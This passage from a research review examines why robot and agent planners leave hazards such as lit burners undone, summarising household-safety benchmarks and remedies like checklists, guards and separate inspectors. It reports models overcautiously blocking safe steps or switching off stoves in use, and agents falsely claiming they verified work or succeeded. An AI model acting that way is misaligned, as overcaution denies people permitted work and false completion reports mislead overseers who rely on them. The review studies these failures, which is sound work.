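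Other designers build the completion signal into the policy. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), one network produces both the next movements and the probability that the current subtask is done. *SEES* (2026) adds a similar output to an existing policy, and a counter that resets whenever the probability falls below a threshold, presumably so that one stray high estimate doesn't end the subtask. Its stopping times were still off by an average of 10.8 steps.

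A policy can also wrongly treat the robot's position as a sign of progress. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a real robot close its gripper too early, so that it missed the cup it was meant to pick up. The robot's policy, π0, receives both camera images and readings of the arm's position. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot still moved on to the destination with an empty gripper, although the cup was in plain view.

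When the researchers blanked out the position readings, this happened in only 17 of 50 trials. But the policy's success rate on normal attempts also fell from 70 to 40 percent, so it needed the readings. The closed gripper worked like a false completion signal for the grasping step.

### Learning when the episode ends at success

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trying actions and receiving rewards over many attempts, called episodes. Designers often end an episode when the policy succeeds. Xiao and colleagues did this when they trained their policy further, ending each episode once the detector's score passed 0.5 or time ran out. The policy received one reward at that point.

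Many training methods also discount later rewards, so that success is worth slightly less the longer it takes. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99 per step, the return from succeeding after *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ. Making tea in five steps returns 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. Turning off the burner before pouring adds a sixth step and lowers the return to 0.99⁶, or about 0.941. The difference is small, but it always favors leaving the burner on. Without a discount, both would return 1, so the reward would favor neither.

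Turning off the burner after pouring doesn't change the policy's return, because the episode is already over. Training never rewards that step or gives the policy practice at it. If the robot turns off the burner in a real kitchen, it must have learned to do so some other way, such as from human demonstrations.

The simulator also resets the scene, so the next episode starts with the burner off. Each episode ends before a burner left on can do any harm, just as the brakeman at Graniteville left before his omission did harm.

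As with the search planner, changing the goal changes the result. If the policy earns the reward only when the tea is poured and the burner is off, the five-step version returns nothing and the six-step version returns 0.941. A penalty would also work, though somebody has to think of including it. If ending with the burner on takes *c* off the final reward, the five-step version returns 0.951 × (1 − *c*), which is less than 0.941 once *c* is more than about 0.01, so a small penalty is enough here.

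### Three reasons for the same omission

Most of these studies test whether a system reached its stated goal before it stopped. A robot that pours the tea and stops with the burner still on passes if the goal was only "tea poured." Better stopping decisions won't prevent this, and the remedy depends on why the robot didn't turn off the burner.

Perhaps nobody specified the condition, as in both versions of the tea example, where the system does exactly what its goal or reward favors. The closest human case is the cook who never planned to turn off the gas, but in the robot's case the person who wrote the goal made the mistake.

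The planner may also fail to infer a condition that nobody stated. People who ask for tea don't usually mention turning off the burner, because they expect the listener to know to do it. A language model trained on plenty of text about stoves would probably give the right answer if asked whether the burner should be turned off, but it can still leave that step out of a plan.

The tests by Lu and colleagues include three levels of reminder that help identify this cause. The mildest tells the model to consider possible hazards, the next tells it to list the risks before planning, and the strongest states the safety conditions. If a robot turns off the burner only with the strongest reminder, it can do the step but doesn't infer on its own that it should.

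Here the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, like a doctor who knows that kidney disease affects drug doses but doesn't think of it when prescribing for a particular patient. This resembles a human lapse, except that a lapse also requires an intention, and the step never entered the model's plan.

Finally, the step may have dropped out of the planner's context, which is the text and images it receives each time it chooses an action. The models that Chen and colleagues tested could see only their last 20 turns, although some tasks allowed up to 40 steps. If a model noted on its third turn that it must turn off the burner later, and then spent a long time looking for a clean cup, the note would be gone by the 24th turn.

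Images can disappear in the same way. Without extra memory, the models that Wei and colleagues tested kept at most 32 images, and each search or trip across the room added eight. Four such actions could push out the picture of the lit burner, but the record of turning it on would remain.

Only this third cause resembles forgetting, because the planner had the step but lost it before it was due. Wei and colleagues built a memory that could prevent some of these losses by keeping a written list of outstanding obligations. If the instruction is to turn off any running faucets, the robot adds a faucet to the list when it sees running water. The faucet stays on the list until the robot sees that the water has stopped, even if it has already issued the command to turn it off.

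On tasks that depended on what the robot had seen earlier, removing the memory cut one model's success rate from 34.4 to 17.8 percent in one simulator, but only from 37.8 to 33.3 percent in the other. Success rates on routine tasks barely changed. The memory also stores facts about the scene, so this result doesn't show how much the list of obligations contributed.

Memory probably matters most when the robot can't see what it needs to know. On tabletop tasks where everything was in view, the planner that Hu and colleagues tested succeeded about 59 percent of the time with its full history and 60 percent with only the latest step. A burner in another room would be out of view, as the switch at Graniteville was.

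It can be hard to tell which cause is responsible. When a person misses a step only some of the time, that suggests forgetting. But a language model can give different answers to the same request, so it may infer the step on one run and not on the next without having forgotten anything. It can also ignore text that is still in its context, as the judge models did when they made little use of the full task description. To identify a lost step, researchers would have to examine what the model received when the step was due.

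When a step drops out of a model's context, it is gone all at once, and a cue can't bring it back as it can after a human lapse. If the robot later sees the flame, it can't recall its earlier note and has to work out again that the burner should be off.

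## Household robots that leave the stove on

A burner that a robot leaves lit is an omission hazard, a danger caused by something the robot did not do. Researchers have begun to measure how often machine planners create such hazards, though almost entirely in simulated homes. The most direct test is IS-Bench, which has 161 scenarios containing 388 safety risks.

To choose the risks, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o propose safety principles for household scenes, then removed any whose risks were very rare or hard to simulate. The 30 that remained include turning off burners after use, turning off sinks and closing refrigerators. Some ordinary chores already involved these risks, and the researchers added hazards to others, for instance by putting a bottle of oil on a stove.

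### From instruction to score

Suppose the instruction is to cook noodles. Besides the usual images and record of earlier actions, the model receives a list of objects and the goal conditions. At each step it chooses one of 18 actions, such as "turn on", "open" or "done". An unsafe attempt might go like this:

| Robot's action | What happens in the scoring |
|---|---|
| Puts the pot on the stove | No safety condition applies yet |
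| Turns on the stove | The program checks that nothing flammable is nearby, and from now on the stove must be off again by the end |
| Waits for the noodles to cook | The goal condition becomes true |
| Outputs "done" | The program finds the stove still on |

The robot completed the task, but not safely. It met one of the two conditions its actions triggered, so it scores 50 percent for meeting conditions. The attempt would have counted as safe if the robot had turned off the stove before outputting "done".

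About 24 percent of the conditions in IS-Bench are precautions, such as keeping flammable things away, which the program checks just before the risky action. The other 76 percent are follow-up duties, such as turning off the stove, which the robot must carry out by the end of the attempt.

The final scene shows whether a robot carried out a follow-up duty, such as turning off a burner, but not how long the burner was lit. It doesn't show whether the robot took a precaution in time. If a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the plate ends up clean, but the apple has already touched the dirt.

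Some follow-up duties are not post-completion steps. The robot can turn off the burner, for example, before it meets the goal. But the prompt may encourage the model to omit follow-up duties. It includes an instruction to output "done" once the model's earlier actions have completed the task, and it lists only the task's goals unless the researchers add the safety conditions. It also has a rule about turning on the sink before filling a container, but none about turning it off. In one unsafe plan that Lu and colleagues use as an illustration, the robot fills a mug and leaves the water running.

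### What the models left undone

All the models received at least a general reminder to consider hazards, so the results don't show how they would behave without one. With only that reminder, GPT-4o completed 81.3 percent of its tasks but just 33.8 percent safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest safe completion rate, at 42.5 percent.

These low rates don't mean that the robots usually left the stove on. A single missed condition makes the whole task unsafe, and most of the models' failures were on precautions:

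| Model | Precautions taken | Follow-up duties carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.5% | 82.4% |
| InternVL3-78B | 18.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.9% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.8% | 55.2% |

The models in the table therefore left between 10 and 45 percent of their follow-up duties undone. This is the closest IS-Bench comes to a rate for omission hazards, but it also includes duties such as closing a cabinet or a refrigerator, and opening and closing things were among the most common actions. Lu and colleagues report results by the timing of the condition, not by appliance, so a model could score well by closing doors reliably and still leave burners on.

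They suggest that models do better on follow-up duties because they can work out what remains from the written record of their actions alone. If the record includes "turn on stove", the model has a reminder at every step, but it has to look carefully at the images to notice a bottle of oil beside the burner.

The rates can also mislead because they count only the conditions that a model's own actions triggered. If a robot never turns on the stove, the rate doesn't include whether it would have turned it off. In one setting, Qwen2.5-VL-32B took 100 percent of the precautions its actions called for but completed less than 2 percent of its tasks.

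The commercial models' completion rates are all multiples of 1.25 percent, which suggests that these models ran on 80 tasks rather than 161. With so few tasks, a five-point difference between two models could easily be chance. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### What safety prompts gained and cost

Lu and colleagues also tested their two stronger reminders, one asking for reasoning about risks and the other stating the safety conditions. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed safely:

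| Model | General reminder | Reasoning about risks | Conditions stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% / 33.8% | 53.8% / 33.8% | 76.3% / 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% / 42.5% | 75.0% / 52.5% | 66.3% / 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5% / 33.8% | 67.5% / 40.0% | 76.3% / 65.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% / 38.8% | 56.3% / 33.8% | 83.8% / 66.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.5% / 22.5% | 22.5% / 13.8% | 30.0% / 15.0% |

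Reasoning about risks made the robots more careful but less useful. Across all the models tested, it raised the share of conditions met by 9.3 percentage points and lowered task completion by 9.4 points. For the five models in the table, safe completion rose by an average of only half a point. The two Gemini models improved, GPT-4o stayed the same, and the other two got worse.

Stating the safety conditions worked much better, raising safe completion by 16 to 34 points for every model in the table except GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also completed more tasks than before. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is noticing risks, since capable models can follow safety conditions when given them.

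That explanation fits the precautions well, since GPT-4o took 16.7 percent of them with a general reminder and 94.1 percent with the conditions stated. It fits the follow-up duties less well. GPT-4o's rate for those rose only from 81.5 to 90.0 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 90.5 to 89.0 percent. Even with explicit instructions, these models left about one follow-up duty in ten undone. Some attempts may have ended before the robot reached the step, but the omissions can't be explained by the models not knowing about it.

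The reasoning prompt also included a question about what the robot would need to do after the task, with turning off the power or gas as an example. GPT-4o still carried out 79.4 percent of follow-up duties, slightly fewer than before. Like the static cue in the spaceship game, the advice was there from the start rather than appearing when the step was due.

In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the timing of safety advice. Their program keeps a record of states such as "faucet on", including for objects the robot can no longer see, and checks it against a set of safety rules. It adds advice to the model's prompt only when a rule applies. On IS-Bench, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's safe completion rate by 30.3 percent, apparently meaning percentage points. The timing may account for only part of the gain, because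 the program also supplies the record and instructions for dealing with each hazard.

### A guard that checks only the next action

Another approach keeps the planner unchanged and adds a separate model to check its choices. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict from an image whether a proposed action is risky. If the robot is about to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it, the guard should flag the action.

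The tests of the guard used only the 59 IS-Bench tasks that include precautions, and they left out the conditions that apply when the robot finishes. The list of possible actions was the same as in IS-Bench except that it lacked "done", so the guard never had to judge whether the robot should stop. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the guard would keep a robot from leaving the stove on.

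This kind of guard has trouble with omissions because the robot doesn't propose the action it leaves out. The guard would have to treat "done" as an action and check whether stopping is safe. It would also need to detect that the burner is on, and Choi and colleagues give a lit stove outside the camera's view as an example of a hazard their guard could miss.

The test does show how often guards flag safe steps as risky. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested in the same role, caught about 88 percent of the risky steps but recognized only 42.8 percent of the safe steps as safe. The paper's own larger guard recognized 61.5 percent. A robot stopped at every other step would have trouble finishing a meal's preparation.

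Models from 2026 are overcautious too. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed models scenes from computer-generated video and asked how a robot should respond. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a fully correct response 56.1 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 55.8 percent. When the robot could safely have gone ahead, Claude chose a more cautious response in 49.2 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 41.7 percent.

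Recognizing a hazard didn't guarantee a good response either. One part of the test showed the models a sequence of images, and some of its tasks needed safeguards. Even when GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the hazard and the type of response needed, the handling it proposed was inadequate 27.1 percent of the time. Cui and colleagues did not test whether robots leave hazards behind when they finish a task.

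### If it is on, it must eventually be off

IS-Bench runs a plan in a simulator to find out whether it is safe. A program can also check the plan itself against a formal rule, before the robot moves. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. The rule for an oven is:

G(oven on → F(oven off))

G means "at every step" and F means "at this step or a later one", so the rule requires that whenever the oven is on, it must be off later in the plan. A plan that ends with the oven on breaks the rule. The rule sets no deadline, so a plan that leaves the oven on for ten hours before switching it off passes. Zhan and colleagues show how to add a ten-minute limit, but the simulators they used don't track time well enough to check it.

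Zhan and colleagues gave large models ordering rules of this type in plain English to translate into the notation. GPT-5 got 99.3 percent right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 96.8 percent. The models were much worse at rules about forbidden states, such as never having paper near a lit stove. Models that translated an ordering rule correctly sometimes still broke it in their plans. This is further evidence that a planner can leave the oven on without misunderstanding the rule.

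On 91 long household tasks, 86.9 percent of GPT-5.5's plans and 87.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's were both safe and successful. These figures cover several kinds of safety rule, including rules about dirty food and wet electronics, so they don't show how often a plan left an appliance on.

In one of the sample tasks, the written goal requires a hazard. The task is to cook some food, and the goal conditions require the oven to be on with a saucepan on top, which describes the middle of cooking rather than the end. The safety rules require the oven to be off eventually. If the goal conditions must hold at the end, as the prompt says, no plan can satisfy both. The models' high scores suggest that few tasks have this conflict or that the checker accepts goal conditions that were met earlier.

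Zhan and colleagues also measured what happened when they added the formal rules to the prompt. They did this for written plans and, in a different simulator with other tasks, for plans that a simulated robot carried out. The table gives the share that were both safe and successful:

| Model | Plans, no safety prompt | Plans, rules stated | Carried out, no safety prompt | Carried out, rules stated |
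|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.3% | 67.7% | 22.9% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.4% | 84.6% | 19.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6% | 76.3% | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.2% | 88.8% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

Stating the rules improved every model's plans without reducing task success. When the robot had to carry out the plans, only GPT-5 benefited. Task completion fell by 3 to 9 percentage points for the other three models, and their share of safe successes also fell. Newer models had a higher share of safe successes, with 51.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 41.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 when the rules were stated.

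Many failures in execution had causes other than forgotten steps, such as robots bumping into open cabinet doors or carrying lit candles past towels. None of GPT-5's 100 attempts at 20 candle tasks was both safe and successful. The poor results with stated rules therefore show that a safe plan is not enough, but they don't show that the rules fail to prevent omissions.

A formal checker can also identify the exact step where a plan breaks a rule. Zhan and colleagues gave this information to Claude Opus 4.7 and let it revise its plan up to three times, which raised its share of safe successes by 14.6 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged the plans instead of the checker, the share rose by only 8.5 points, probably because the model missed nearly 83 percent of the unsafe attempts.

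### After the robot stops

Most simulated tests end when the robot stops, so they can record that a stove is on but not what happens next. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang et al., 2026) continues the simulation after the robot stops in two of its 20 tasks.

In one of these, a smoke alarm alerts the robot while a pan of oil is heating on the stove. The robot can go to the kitchen or switch off the stove over the home's network. It is scored on a list of checks it never sees: the stove must be off at the end, the pan must never have caught fire, and the robot must tell the resident without calling emergency services. If nobody turns off the stove, the oil ignites 170 seconds after the alarm, and the robot fails even if it stopped acting long before then.

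Six models attempted each of the 20 tasks twice. The table gives their totals and their successes in three of the tasks:

| Model | All tasks (of 40) | Oil heating: stove must go off (of 2) | Resident cooking: stove must stay on (of 2) | Resident has left: close up the house (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
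| Gemma 4 31B | 21 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the tests with oil heating in a pan, the study's counts imply that every model switched off the stove in every episode where it was dangerous, including those where the pan was already on fire. The models lost points for other reasons, such as calling emergency services when there was no fire.

These tasks required no memory, because the alarm drew attention to the stove. The robot was also responding to a hazard someone else had created, which is easier than keeping track of what it has left unfinished itself.

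The alarm also led to the opposite error, turning off a stove that was in use. GPT-6 Astra switched off the stove within about half a second, before looking at any image, both when a pan was on fire and when the resident was cooking dinner. Five of the six models failed the cooking task both times. People won't want a robot in the kitchen that turns off every stove it can reach, even though it will not leave one on.

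The last column shows something closer to an omission hazard. After the resident left, the robot should have shut the window, switched off the lamp and secured the door without an alarm or a request to prompt it. No model locked up the home in any of the 12 attempts. The models may not have inferred that the job was theirs, which would make this a failure to work out an unstated condition rather than a lapse.

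In another task, the resident asks the robot to bring in a parcel, and the robot has to secure the front door at the end, which is much like a post-completion step. The models succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts, but some of the failures may have involved the parcel rather than the door.

Overreaction may not be more common than leaving things undone, although ElMallah and colleagues emphasize it. Of the 122 failed episodes, 42 involved a forbidden action and 16 a missed intervention, such as an emergency call. In 59, an object or part of the house was in the wrong state, such as an unlocked door, a lit lamp or a mug on the wrong table, and many of these were also things the robot had left undone. In 102 of the failed episodes, the model itself chose to stop.

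Showing the models the cost of each action made omissions slightly more likely. GPT-6 Astra passed 12 of the 20 tasks without this information and 10 with it, though each task was run only once, so the difference could be chance. In one case, it left the laundry in the dryer and messaged the resident instead, calling this "the best inexpensive option". A search planner that minimizes cost leaves the burner on for much the same reason.

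### From simulated kitchens to real ones

The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety tests for robots are concentrated in household simulators, which leave out much of what happens in a home. IS-Bench has no people in it, so nobody turns off a burner the robot forgot or puts a dish towel on one it left lit. In HomeLoop, time stops while the model chooses its next action. ElMallah and colleagues also ran most of their episodes in one house. When they tested Gemma in ten others, its success rate on comparable tasks fell from 60.3 to 42.0 percent.

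The models' safe completion rates also depend on which hazards Lu and colleagues chose. With more refrigerators and fewer dirty plates in the test, the rates would probably have been higher, although the models would have been no safer. These rates are therefore more useful for comparing models or prompts on the same test than for predicting how often a household robot would leave the stove on.

Zhan and colleagues tested only one task on real hardware. A tabletop robot arm had to heat corn in a microwave that already had an aluminum can inside. The safe plan removed the can first, and the unsafe plan didn't. The checker's result for the unsafe plan matched what happened in the physical test. The missing step was a precaution to take before heating, so the test didn't cover steps that come after the task.

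None of these studies reports an accident in which a working household robot left an appliance on, so they provide no real-world rate to compare with the simulated ones. Choi and colleagues based their risk categories partly on hospital records, but those records describe injuries to people in general rather than accidents with robots. An absence of reported accidents would be weak evidence of safety unless robots had used stoves often enough for an accident to be likely.

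## Which human remedies carry over to machine planners

A cash machine that returns the card before dispensing cash works whatever the customer is thinking, but a beep helps only if the customer notices it and knows what it means. So if a robot leaves a burner on for a different reason than a forgetful cook does, redesigning the task may still prevent the omission, but a reminder may not.

### Same task, different mind

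The best reason to expect human remedies to carry over is that a robot making tea faces the same task as a person. Turning off the burner comes after pouring the tea, no later step depends on it, and a full cup makes the job look finished. These features make the step easy for either a person or a robot to leave out.

AI models have made a similar omission in a survival game. In *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 models each played a character in the same world for seven hours. A player could build a shelter from 37 pieces and then fit a lock to the door. The lock needed only two units of wood and one of stone, and the game's guide described both jobs on the same page. Five models finished the shelter, and three of them fitted the lock. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on to other things once the piece counter reached 37 out of 37, probably because it acted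 as a false completion signal.

The models coped better when something visibly went wrong. Every model whose character ran out of food eventually found some, but a missing lock causes no error. This was a single run, though, and nobody had asked for a lock, so the two models may have decided it wasn't worth fitting.

The main objection to applying human remedies to robots is that psychologists explain the human error by how memory works, and a robot's memory works differently. A program doesn't get tired, and it can keep a list for a year without losing an item. It may also miss a step because its plan never included it. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) tested how language models plan in physically risky situations and found that missing steps were the main cause of failure across all the models.

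Even a perfect list may not be enough for a machine planner, because, as *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) points out, remembering the right intention doesn't guarantee acting on it at the right time. In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) took eight language models through a simulated week in which they had to remember tasks such as taking medicine at 21:00. Of the tasks that came up on one day and fell due on a later one, the models did 21 of 56 on time (37.5 percent) with a written to-do list and 25 of 56 (44.6 percent) without one. The difference could be chance, but the list clearly didn't solve the problem.

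### Ask the planner, then watch it

A simple test can show whether a robot lacks the knowledge or fails to use it. The experimenter asks the planner whether the burner should be off after the task, then gives it the task and checks whether it turns the burner off. A planner that answers wrongly needs instruction, while one that answers correctly but leaves the burner on needs a prompt or a design that makes the step unavoidable.

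Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, came close to running this test. They put hazards into simulated kitchens, including an unattended lit stove, and showed each scene to two copies of the same model. One copy had to say whether there was a hazard. The other had a household task to do and had to choose the next action, which should have been to deal with the hazard. The table gives results for the stove, first when the models saw only camera images and then when they also had a written description of the scene:

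| Model | Named the hazard (images) | Acted on it (images) | Named the hazard (with description) | Acted on it (with description) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 29.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 ER | 96.7% | 10.2% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95.8% | 4.2% | 99.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94.4% | 12.1% | 100.0% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.1% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 34.4% |

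With images alone, these models nearly always pointed out the lit stove when asked but seldom dealt with it while doing a task, so lack of knowledge can't explain the failures. Most of their wrong choices were steps toward the household task. The written description closed the gap for the two Gemini models and narrowed it for the others, so the form of the information affected whether the models used it.

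The stove was the easiest of the six hazards. Across all six, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 92.5 percent of the hazards and dealt with 60.1 percent, even with the description. It was tested on only 100 scenes, so its figures are rough.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Asking about hazards hints that there are some, and nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had put none. The robot hadn't lit the stove itself, so these results are about noticing a danger rather than finishing a task it had started.

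*SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, pairs each harmful task with a harmless one that looks much the same, to control for models that flag tasks as dangerous indiscriminately. When the models answered without reasoning first, their answer was to stop in 62 to 73 percent of the harmful tasks, but also in 38 to 44 percent of the harmless ones. When they reasoned first, they connected the facts but still confirmed the harmful action.

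Researchers have found similar gaps in tasks unrelated to safety. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested whether Gemma 2 27B could work out which option a standard decision rule favored and then choose it. Its written reasoning was correct 89 percent of the time, but the model didn't reliably choose the option it had worked out. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) distinguishes two failures. A model can show general knowledge of a risk but fail to identify it in a particular case, or it can identify the risk and still go ahead.

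A test designed for omissions would let the robot light the burner itself. Just before the robot outputs "done", the experimenter would copy the whole run and ask only the copy about the burner. This is impossible with a person, because the question would remind them. If the copy answers that the burner is lit and should be off, but the original stops anyway, the planner had the information and didn't use it. If the copy answers that the burner is off or that its state is unknown, the fact that it was lit has probably dropped out of the context. If the copy answers that the burner is lit but gives no reason to turn it off, the planner's version of the job never included that step.

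### Designs that change the task

A burner that switches itself off when someone lifts the pot doesn't depend on anything in the cook's mind, so it should work equally well for a robot. It would switch off even if the robot's programmer never thought of that step. None of the studies discussed here has tried an automatic shut-off with a robot.

The robot's own software can also enforce a step. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Thea, a control system with fixed checks that the language model can't skip or override. For example, before the robot moves, the program takes a new reading of the space around it and blocks or shortens the move if there isn't enough room. A similar check could reject the model's report that a task is done while a burner the robot lit is still on. Thea's checks cover only movement of the robot's base, so they show that the mechanism is practical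 but not how well it would work for stoves.

Moving a step before the goal relies on people wanting the goal enough to stay for it, as bank customers wait for their cash. A search planner is even more dependable, because it includes every step it needs to reach its goal. For example, if a stove holds the kettle in place until the gas is off, and the planner's model includes this fact, every plan that ends with poured tea will also turn off the burner. In reinforcement learning, the step would come before the reward, so the robot would practice it.

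A language model that didn't know about the lock would try to lift the kettle, fail and have to work out why. Results from the survival game suggest that it would usually find the cause. Every model whose building site the game rejected eventually found a valid one, although MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 468 rejections. Repeatedly pulling at a kettle of boiling water would be dangerous, so the stove should also send the robot a message explaining what is wrong.

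### Prompts when the step is due

A well-timed cue helps people by reminding them of something they already intended to do. It has to catch their attention, and if it appears too often they stop noticing it. A language model receives the whole prompt each time it chooses an action, so a reminder in the prompt always reaches the model. But the model may have no stored intention, so the reminder has to state what to do.

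Timing still seems to matter. In *SEAM*, the models sometimes needed a fact about the person concerned to identify an action as harmful. When that fact was on the current page, their answer was to stop in 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks, compared with 2 to 14 percent when it had appeared in an email several screens earlier. Having the fact on the current page also lowered the rate of confirming the harmful action by 17 to 27 percentage points.

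Reminders that arrive on a timer did less well. In Liu and Gabriel's simulated week, each model also did runs with a regular nudge to consider checking things it couldn't see, such as the clock or its email. The researchers scored each model with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of due tasks the model did, *FP* is the number of actions it took that weren't due, and *FN* is the number of due tasks it missed. A model that does 8 of 10 due tasks and takes 4 actions that weren't due scores 16 / (16 + 4 + 2), or about 73 percent.

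| Help given | Average F1 | Unneeded actions, all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 |
| Written to-do list | 62.8% | 134 |
| Reminders the model could switch on | 65.1% | 178 |
| Automatic reminder every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 |
| Automatic reminder every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 |

The automatic reminders more than doubled unneeded actions. People tend to tune out a constant prompt, but these models seem to have treated it as a cue to act. The half-hourly reminder helped a little with tasks that depended on hidden information other than the time, but the models still missed about five out of six of them. The reminders never specified which task was due, so this is evidence against frequent, vague reminders, not against specific ones such as the advice that improved results on IS-Bench when a safety rule applied.

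Ordinary software can also keep track of what remains to be done. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) describes a system that stores each pending task as a record, uses program code to track whether it is still open, and relies on the model only for narrower judgments about the current situation. The system produced the best results so far on PM-Bench, and small models using it beat a large model using the earlier aids. A household robot could open such a record whenever it lights a burner.

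### A checklist before "done"

A checklist helps people by reminding them of an item and making them look at it. Pilots and surgical teams often answer from memory, so they get only the reminder. A language model can similarly confirm that a burner is off because its own record contains "turn off burner", even if the command failed.

Language models readily confirm things that aren't true. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failures by agents working on computing tasks. The agent finished with a report in 35 of them, and in all 35 it stated that it had verified every requirement. In three cases the agent had noticed a discrepancy but attributed it to something else, such as a fault in its own test.

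Robots make the same mistake. When agents in *RoboARCade* (2026) ended a run because they believed the task was complete, they had failed 33 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the model and how it controlled the robot. When they moved on from one named subtask to another, they had left the earlier one undone 32 to 75 percent of the time.

When agents misjudge whether they have finished a job, they mostly report success when they have failed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), three agents correctly reported success in 120 of the 126 cases where they had succeeded. So a checklist that the model fills in itself would rarely hold up a finished job but would let many unfinished ones through.

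A model's tendency to declare failed runs done can vary, though. In *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra declared 24 percent of its failed runs done and gave up on the rest. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the same model claimed success in 70.9 percent of its failures. The two studies used different tasks and software, and either could explain the difference.

Some developers now specify what counts as evidence. Under the instructions in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), only a command with visible output or a direct inspection of the result counts, not descriptions or old logs. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) warns against relying on a weaker check that a wrong answer could also pass. For a burner, one such check would be "the command ran without an error". The paper also tells the checker to treat the absence of a step that anyone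 would expect as a likely fault, which could catch the omission of a step that nobody had specified. But a language model may not follow these instructions.

The reliability of the item therefore depends on where the answer comes from:

| How the robot confirms "burner off" | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The model reads its own record of actions | The command failed, or someone has relit the burner |
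| The model looks at a camera image | The flame is out of view, or the model misreads the image |
| A program reads a sensor on the stove | The sensor is faulty, or nobody put that burner on the list |

Checking actions against images can help a good deal. Wei and colleagues had a model compare images from before and after each action and count the action as successful only if the images showed its effect. When they removed this check and the recovery procedure that went with it, Qwen3.8-27B's success on tasks where things went wrong fell from 65.4 to 21.5 percent in one simulator and from 39.2 to 27.7 percent in the other. On routine tasks, the model did slightly better without the check.

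A robot can also check so much that it fails to finish its task. Wei and colleagues limited how often the robot could look again or repeat a search. Without those limits, overall success fell from 43.3 to 25.7 percent in one simulator and from 32.2 to 20.4 percent in the other, as the model kept confirming what it had already seen instead of acting.

Bai and colleagues had less success with automatic checks on whether the robot had grasped or placed an object. Such checks can miss a failed task because a robot can carry out every action correctly and still not achieve the goal. The checks agreed with human judgments 88.6 percent of the time, but across 60 runs in each condition, the percentages work out to 14 false claims of success with no checks, 13 when the program reported failed actions, and 15 when it also retried them.

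Like the guard that screened only proposed actions, these checks can't catch a step the robot never tries. To catch an omission, the program has to check the state of the kitchen when the robot is about to stop, starting with everything the robot has switched on. None of these studies tested such a final check using a stove's own sensor.

### A separate inspector

A second person may notice what the first one missed, but only if they don't share the same hurry or expectations. The crew of Flight 1141 shared both. Similarly, an inspector built on the same language model as the planner may repeat the planner's mistake.

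The results so far suggest that what the inspector sees may matter more than which model it uses. Bai and colleagues took false claims of success from 23 tasks and showed a fresh judge only the final images the robot had already received. The judge recognized the failure in 70.2 percent of the false claims by Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.9 percent of those by GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6 Astra, the judge was a fresh instance of the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 had made 69.7 percent of its false claims without taking another look, and GPT-6 Astra had made 92.1 percent of its false claims that way.

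By contrast, the judges of customer-service agents mentioned earlier read the whole record and tended to accept a confident closing message. Those tasks were different and the models were older, but the combined results favor giving the inspector the evidence without the worker's account. Designers also need to know how often a judge rejects good work, because one that rejected everything would catch every false claim. The robot's existing images also won't help if it never pointed its camera at the burner.

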